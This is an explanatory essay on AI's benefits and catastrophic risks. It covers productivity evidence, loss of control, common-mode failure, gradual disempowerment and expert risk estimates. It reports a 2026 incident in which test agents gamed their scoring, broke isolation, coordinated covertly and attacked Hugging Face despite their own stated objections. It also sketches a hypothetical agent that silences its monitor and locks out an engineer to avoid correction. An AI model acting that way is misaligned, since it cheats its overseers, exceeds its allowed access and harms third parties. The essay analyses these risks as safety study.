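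Rentosertib, a drug for a deadly scarring of the lungs, is one of the most advanced examples of a drug discovered with AI. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to block and the molecule to block it with. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial mainly tested safety, so only a larger trial can establish whether the drug works.

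Some of OpenAI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 have been verified, but others have not. In October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The same model produced the result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, that the company claimed in September. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a computer language whose software checks every step. If a proof passes, mathematicians need only confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about. They can then rely on the result even though nobody understands how the model found it. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, so they remain claims until other mathematicians have checked them.

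Even a correct proof may not have a practical use for decades, if ever. For now, the benefit is mainly to mathematics.

### Why the gains shrink in the wider economy

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effect on software from writing code to the use of finished products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the research in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

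One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which programmers spend 35 writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes them 2.8 times as fast at writing code, those 35 hours become 12.5 and the whole release takes 77.5. The team can then produce about 29% more releases in the same time. Customers may not want the extra releases, or may not have time to try them.

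Profits have changed even less. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures come from companies' own answers, and many may not know whether AI affected their profit. AI could also be making people better off without making the companies that use it more profitable, because competition may force them to pass their savings on to customers through lower prices.

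AI may also be closing off some young people's first jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026) did not find widespread job losses, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Higher interest rates and over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic could account for some of the gap.

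If AI does cause much of the gap, productivity studies can overstate its benefits. An assistant that helps a beginner work almost as well as a veteran is good for the beginners a firm employs. But the firm may then need fewer of them, and a study of its current staff leaves out the people it never hired.

### Which systems produce the benefits?

Most of the benefits with solid evidence come from systems that already exist, and many of these can do only one job.

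| What produces the benefit | What researchers have measured | What nobody has shown yet |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | More breast cancers found; fewer injury crashes on city streets; accurate protein structures | Fewer deaths from breast cancer; safe driving on freeways |
| General models already released | Faster writing and customer service; better clinical notes; better learning in one physics course | Healthier patients; higher profits at most companies |
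| Models not yet built | Nothing | Cures for most major diseases |

OpenAI's mathematical model falls between the last two rows, because it exists but the public cannot use it.

The benefits of models not yet built are forecasts. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of someone building an AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works as millions of copies. That progress might include doubling the human lifespan. He argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that this kind of AI could make discoveries like these at least ten times as often.

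Clinical trials could still delay this. Approval typically takes seven to eight years, so an AI would have to discover a drug within the first two or three years for patients to benefit within ten. Amodei expects trials to become quicker, since many are slow because the drugs barely work and researchers need a lot of patients to detect any effect. A drug that works very well would need a smaller and shorter trial. This is plausible, but the 2024 count gives it little support so far, because AI-discovered drugs failed in phase II about as often as other drugs.

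## How could dependence on poorly understood AI lead to catastrophe?

Most AI failures harm few people before someone fixes the fault. A failure could become a catastrophe if it did enormous harm before anyone understood it, or if people could not switch the system off without causing great harm. People are more likely to miss a dangerous fault in a system they do not understand, and a faulty system is harder to switch off when they depend on it.

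People who fear a catastrophe describe three main ways in which it could happen:

- Loss of control: people cannot stop or correct a misbehaving AI system.
- Common-mode failure: many institutions fail at once because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw.
- Gradual disempowerment: people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made them necessary.

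### How could people lose control of an AI system?

Suppose a company trains an agent to keep computer networks running. It could lead to a disaster in five steps.

1. Training rewards something nobody intended. The company rewards the agent whenever a monitoring program reports no outages. Repairing a fault earns the reward, but so does silencing the monitor. The company cannot tell from the weights which habit the agent has learned.
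2. Tests miss the problem. The agent may have no chance to silence the monitor in the tests, or it may behave better because it recognises them as tests (evaluation awareness).
3. Customers give the agent wide access. After a year of good results, hospitals and power companies let it change passwords and install software without approval. They also dismiss the staff who used to do this work.
4. The agent's goal conflicts with what people want. An engineer plans to shut down part of a network for repairs, which the monitor would count as an outage. The agent can prevent this by locking her out.
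5. People cannot stop the agent in time. It controls the passwords, and switching off every copy would leave the hospitals without working networks.

Opacity matters most in the first two steps, because a company that could read the agent's goals would find the fault before selling the agent. Customers become dependent when they hand over access and dismiss their staff, which is why they cannot simply switch the agent off at the end. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps its access, so even one that only aims at a clean outage report could have a reason to resist correction, without hating people or wanting to stay alive.

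### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

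Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

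The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the answer they needed to submit, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about that program. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found the answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The damage was limited. The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an article by the security company Recorded Future, summarises Hugging Face's findings. Most of the agents' attempts failed, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered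 the models and software it offers to the public. Such changes could have done far more damage, because other organisations might have unknowingly downloaded the altered files.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a security test but advised there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

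OpenAI identified four causes in the agents' behaviour: they cheated, they rarely gave up on impossible tasks, they communicated without permission, and they adopted goals from one another. It found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs and that training had then reinforced it. It also blamed its own decision not to use the safeguards and monitoring it applied elsewhere.

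Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

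The outside investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR has since called for deeper investigations, in which independent researchers could run the models, interview staff and test how particular training data affect behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without such experiments, nobody can be sure why training produced these habits.

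### What do the incidents of 2026 show?

Agents from developers other than OpenAI also got out. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts disclosures from two developers besides OpenAI and notes that the incidents have not caused significant damage. 80,000 Hours is a career advice organisation that has regarded loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

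The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for the first two steps towards loss of control. Training produced harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and the developer did not recognise the danger for weeks. The attack also shows that agents working together can do things that probably none of them could have done alone.

The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting goals or seek power for its own sake. The agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI also started shutting the tests down once it understood what was happening, so this was not a permanent loss of control.

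Nobody depended on these agents, so when OpenAI stopped the tests, it lost research time but no hospital lost its computer network. If customers had been using the same model to run essential services, stopping it could have done more harm than the break-in. We can therefore learn a good deal from the attack about the dangers of AI that people do not understand, but very little about what happens when a society cannot do without the system that is misbehaving.

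### Was it only poor engineering?

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine whose contributors have long criticised predictions of environmental catastrophe, argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. It attributes the attack to ordinary mistakes by OpenAI, which had unknowingly rewarded cheating in training, then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured place to work. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes so that engineers can find its faults before it carries passengers. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

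OpenAI's figures partly support this view. When it ran its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack computer systems in these tests fell, and the largest reduction was more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI made this estimate after using hindsight to improve the monitoring, so it is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

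The essay's explanation of the attack is probably right, but it does not make loss of control less likely. An agent can do great harm without consciousness or a will of its own if training has rewarded the wrong behaviour, as the essay says happened here. OpenAI has far more money and expertise than most companies that will use agents, so others will probably make similar mistakes. The comparison with test flights is also limited, because engineers can keep a prototype away from crowded areas, whereas OpenAI failed to keep its agents away from another company.

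Safeguards that make attacks a hundred times rarer might still not be enough for a widely used model. Suppose an agent without safeguards attacked other systems in 1 task in 1,000, and safeguards cut this to 1 in 100,000. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a day, it would still attempt 100 attacks a day. Most might fail, as most attempts at Hugging Face did, but an attacker that keeps trying needs only a few successes. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

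*Breakthrough Journal* also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the term both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. This is a fair complaint about loose usage. But if alignment means pursuing the goals that developers intend, the July case is a fairly clear example of misalignment, since OpenAI intended the agents to work on their tasks in isolation.

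### Would ordinary controls be enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general reason to doubt that people will lose control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that even if invention is sudden, the later stages take time, and people can learn to control each use.

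They argue that an organisation will not give a system power over important decisions until the system has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Organisations can also give each system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs.

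Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They think research can similarly show whether the assumptions behind AI takeover scenarios are true.

The attack on Hugging Face counts against one of their predictions. They expected agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Their example was a program that played a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI uses the same game to explain what went wrong in July, when agents chasing a score broke into the company.

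The attack does not refute their advice about controls. OpenAI has since tightened its limits on network access and is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe misbehaviour. The idea that a system's faults will show up in less important work is harder to defend. The agents in July mostly misbehaved on tasks they could not solve, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. An office might give an agent thousands of ordinary tasks that it can complete and see no sign of what it would do with an impossible one.

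The essay also leaves out military AI, a large gap because an army that fears losing a war may give an AI agent dangerous powers much sooner than a hospital would.

### Why is deliberate misuse a different argument?

An AI that helps a terrorist design a weapon is doing what its user wants, so the user has not lost control of it. Such misuse could happen even if researchers understood the model perfectly and nobody depended on it. The risk of deliberate misuse therefore depends mainly on what AI can do and who has access to it.

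Opacity makes misuse harder to prevent because developers do not know all of a model's abilities when they release it. A company can't guard against a method of attack that neither it nor its testers have thought of. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who they say considers AI abnormal for this reason.

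They concede that slow adoption offers no protection here, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict models, since rivals can match the best models within months. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws. These measures would also limit the damage from AI agents that attack without being told to.

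### One flaw in many institutions

If farmers across a region all plant the same variety of wheat, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Algorithmic monoculture is the equivalent in decision-making, where many institutions rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can do harm even if nothing breaks down.

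When two firms judge job applicants separately, a good applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects may still get a job at the other. If both firms adopt the same algorithm, it may reject her twice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms sharing an algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement. The algorithm would do better in each firm's tests, but nobody would have tested what happens when all the firms use it.

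A shared model is more dangerous when institutions rely on one another in an emergency. Suppose each of ten hospitals in a city uses AI to manage its emergency department, and each system fails on 1 day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.001¹⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰. If the hospitals share a model whose copies always fail together, the chance is 1 in 1,000, or about once in three years. Sharing the model doesn't make any one hospital fail more often, but it means that when one fails, the other nine can't take its patients.

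A hidden flaw in an AI model could lead to catastrophe if banks, hospitals and power companies all adopted the same model because it was the best available, then dismissed the people who could work without it. The model would pass its tests because the flaw appears only in a rare situation, and nobody could find it by reading the weights. If a war or a faulty update then created that situation everywhere at once, the model would fail in all these institutions together. Recovery would be hard because power companies need working payment systems to buy fuel, banks need electricity, and hospitals need both. Without staff who could take over, an expensive week of disruption could become a collapse of essential services.

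The Flash Crash is the best-known example of automated systems failing together. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 9%. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

American regulators published their explanation almost five months later. A large investor had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts whose value follows share prices. The program sold faster when trading volume rose and took no account of the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster still. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange helped stop the fall. Prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating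 the market that day, and experts still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

The crash shows that automated systems can amplify one another's actions faster than people can understand them. It is a less exact precedent for a flaw in a shared model, because the traders used different programs. It was also unusually easy to undo, because exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades. No similar remedy would exist if a failure in a hospital killed patients. Regulators needed months to work out what had happened in the crash, even though the programs were ordinary software that engineers could read.

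The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence that harmful behavior can spread among agents that share a model. It involved only two models, and nearly all the agents using the message board at the height of the attack behaved in the same harmful way. Agents that had started with no plan to attack anyone joined after reading messages from others. If thousands of companies used copies of one model and those copies could communicate, one company's problem might spread to the rest in the same way.

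### Does slow adoption prevent this?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI too slowly for such a collapse. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they would commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Adoption of newer AI can also look faster than it is. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

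They also believe that institutions learn from failures. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced new automatic trading pauses. They also cite the sepsis program that missed two-thirds of cases as a reason for hospitals to be careful. The program had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as one sign of sepsis. This helped it do well in its developer's tests but was useless as a warning, because a doctor who prescribed antibiotics already suspected an infection.

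But hundreds of hospitals adopted that program before anyone evaluated it independently, and all major American banks now use agents. The 2024 survey is therefore a poor guide to how much essential work now depends on AI.

Even if adoption is slow, everyone could still eventually choose the same supplier. *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and recommends spreading control among many companies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

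A common-mode failure that closes banks for a day seems quite plausible, but one that disables essential services for months would require much deeper dependence on AI than most organisations have today. Common-mode failures are also the easiest of these dangers to prevent without understanding AI any better. Hospitals can use different suppliers, install updates at different times and keep enough trained staff to work by hand. These precautions cost money every year, and a hospital that has never suffered a failure will be tempted to cut them.

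### What is gradual disempowerment?

People could lose control of their society even if no AI system attacked anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These institutions also cannot function without people, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. AI that replaces people weakens both kinds of influence.

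About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce coffee because people who earn wages can buy it. If AI did most of the work, more income would go to the owners of AI systems, and companies would produce what those owners, or the systems themselves, wanted to buy. In a simplified model of this change, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every job. If that is right, workers could be at risk even while their wages are good.

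Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Suppose a government collects $80 billion from ordinary people and $20 billion from AI companies. If it neglects schools and health care until people can pay a tenth less, it loses $8 billion. If people pay only $10 billion and AI companies pay $90 billion, the same neglect costs it $1 billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. An automated force might also follow orders to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse.

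In **culture**, harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. AI systems could write, recommend and spread ideas without human followers. They could also become many people's closest companions, which would give whoever controls the AI systems a great deal of influence over those people.

Officials may come to depend on AI decisions they cannot follow. For example, a minister who cannot understand a law drafted by AI may have to ask another AI to explain it. Dependence grows as people stop learning skills they expect machines to replace. Competition makes this hard to avoid, because a company that has a person check every decision may lose customers to one that does not. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

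People might become richer but have less say in how their society works. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. Even if people remained comfortable, permanently losing control of their future would be a catastrophe as defined here.

A society that has lost much of its influence and skill could also be more vulnerable to a sudden shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. For instance, a country where no one can run the power grid by hand anymore could survive for years, until a flaw disabled the AI that runs the grid.

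### Would institutions notice and change course?

The most natural objection is that people would see their influence shrinking and vote to get it back. Governments have often restrained new industries, and they responded to the attack on Hugging Face within weeks. 80,000 Hours reports that members of Congress asked questions, companies made a joint pledge, and Bernie Sanders wrote a bill to ban superintelligence.

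Economic figures also show little sign of disempowerment so far. Thompson notes that American growth has been average and unemployment has stayed below 5%, while employment has risen even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption. If progress stopped for ten years, people would have much more time to adapt their laws.

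Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one part of society can weaken people's position in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then rely on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence the rules, as tobacco companies did for decades.

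Institutions respond more easily to a dramatic event than to a slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor's own discussion of social media illustrates this. People have blamed its recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about the harm, and regulators have been slow to act. After a car crash, everyone can see that something went wrong and ask who was responsible, but if citizens lose their influence gradually, no single event prompts those questions.

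Even in an emergency, the people in charge may react too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had already run exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an AI company. According to its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring and emergency response lagged far behind what AI could do. These examples concern companies facing a sudden crisis, so they are weaker evidence on whether a democracy could reverse a change over twenty years.

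Much depends on whether people notice the danger while they still have the power to act. Citizens have strong leverage to demand change as long as governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced most of them, a majority might want to reverse course but find that strikes no longer worked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for this by tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions made by AI. But nobody knows how high these figures could go before it was too late to lower them.

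## How likely is a catastrophe, and how good are the estimates?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases, and the published figures are people's judgements. The best known come from surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group, asks people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

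In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

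In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and a group of experts estimated the risk from AI by 2100. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the lower estimates from this tournament. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts answered separately for a slow future, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

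Some researchers have published their estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, drew wide attention in September 2026. *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language article on the Ukrainian site Glavred, quotes Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), cites a still higher figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. At the other extreme, lists of such estimates usually attribute a figure of less than 0.01% to Yann LeCun.

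| Who answered | When | Event | Time span and conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 1,321 researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts: 1,489 researchers, across three versions of the question | December 2024 | The same | No deadline in the main version | Median 10% |
| 89 superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.1% |
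| 89 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress is slow | Median 2% |
| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | The same | By 2100, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Autumn 2026 | Superintelligence kills everyone | No deadline, but mostly because of actions in the next few to ten years | About 50% |
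| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yann LeCun | By 2024 | AI ends humanity | No deadline | Under 0.01% |

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The table's three estimates of about 10% measure different things. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost power. The expert panel's question excludes that future because it counts only outcomes in which at least a tenth of the population dies. Hubinger's estimate is for the death of everyone within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, while 10% between now and 2100 is about 0.14% a year.

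Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic between 2025 and 2030. But the examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends separate estimates for recoverable disasters, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction. It points out that claiming a loss would be permanent requires more evidence than claiming only that it would be severe.

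The expert panel's two answers also leave out the probability of rapid progress, which readers need to calculate the overall risk. A reader who puts it at 25%, and treats every other future as slow, gets a combined risk by 2100 of roughly 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The panel's own probability is hard to establish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. An expert could expect 23% of her colleagues to say this and still give rapid progress a quite different probability. The institute corrected its report after critics noticed the error.

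Estimates may also assume different government policies. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that optimists may be counting on regulation, so their low estimates are a poor argument against it.

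### Who answers, and what they are asked

About 10% of the 19,874 researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Of those who answered some version of the extinction question, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. That is about 760 people, or less than 4% of those invited. Those who didn't answer may hold similar views, but the survey can't show whether they do. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

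Interviews with company staff have the opposite problem. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns of AI risks, released filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading developers. It found them through its own contacts, and many worked on safety, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. People attending a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% beforehand, in answer to a slightly different version of the AI Impacts question.

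Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI in general. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least one of these medians must be a poor guide to the risk. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but did not expect them to be able to take over every occupation until 2098.

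Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed the question. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in the organisation's *FAQ* that people underestimated the soundness of the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. She may be right about the sampling, but even a perfect sample would not explain why respondents gave a higher estimate for the narrower question.

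*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models asked the same question also gave a median answer of 10%. This adds almost no evidence, because developers train models on text that includes news about such surveys.

### How do people arrive at a number?

Most people judge the risk directly. Irving used to put it between 10% and 90%, because he could not justify anything more precise. He later decided that the honest thing was to give the midpoint, 50%. Anyone who hears only the 50% might think he had evidence for even odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. People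 who judge the risk directly may also pick a number because they have heard it from others.

A more careful method is to divide a scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities. The last section described five steps that ended with an agent locking an engineer out of a computer network. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If each is 50%, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each is 80%, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Sensible people could defend either set of numbers, yet the second result is more than ten times the first.

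The steps may also share a cause. For example, if training turns out to be very hard to control, all five could be more likely. Someone who cannot decide whether every step has a 50% chance or every step has an 80% chance should work out the overall probability in each case and average the two, which gives 18%. Using 65% for each step instead gives only 12%.

One way to estimate the risk of catastrophe is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. In the best-known estimate of this kind, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps in 2021 and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. This method gives too low a total if the analyst leaves out other routes to disaster, since three independent routes with a 3% chance each give a combined risk of almost 9%. It can also make disaster look unlikely if the analyst uses many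 steps and sets each probability slightly too low, because the errors compound.

The third method is to find a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and count how many ended badly. Choosing the group is difficult. The rule for safe products given earlier puts the risk at about 8% if someone compares AI with ten revolutionary technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe, but at 0.1% if they compare it with a thousand ordinary inventions. Hinton might reject both groups, because he thinks people have never before created anything that may soon be smarter than they are. Estimating the risk of extinction this way is harder still, because people can only count cases that they survived.

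### Have forecasters been right about AI?

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. AI researchers have also repeatedly revised their forecasts. In 2022 they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2059, but two years later they expected this by 2042.

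The institute's experts think rapid AI progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. If they have again expected too little progress, they have probably underestimated the overall risk too. Their past underestimates of progress don't prove this, since AI could advance quickly without killing anyone.

Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no record of predicting human-level AI either. A good record on everyday questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. Forecasters usually receive a penalty equal to the square of the gap between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001,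 and one who said 0.01% gets almost none. The first may have overstated the risk a hundredfold, but an ordinary mistake on another question would affect her score far more.

Forecasts of smaller disasters can build a useful record sooner. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters predict losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Observers can check the predictions about small losses within a few years, but forecasters who are good at predicting hospital outages may be bad at predicting extinction, which could happen in a completely different way.

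### Should governments use these numbers?

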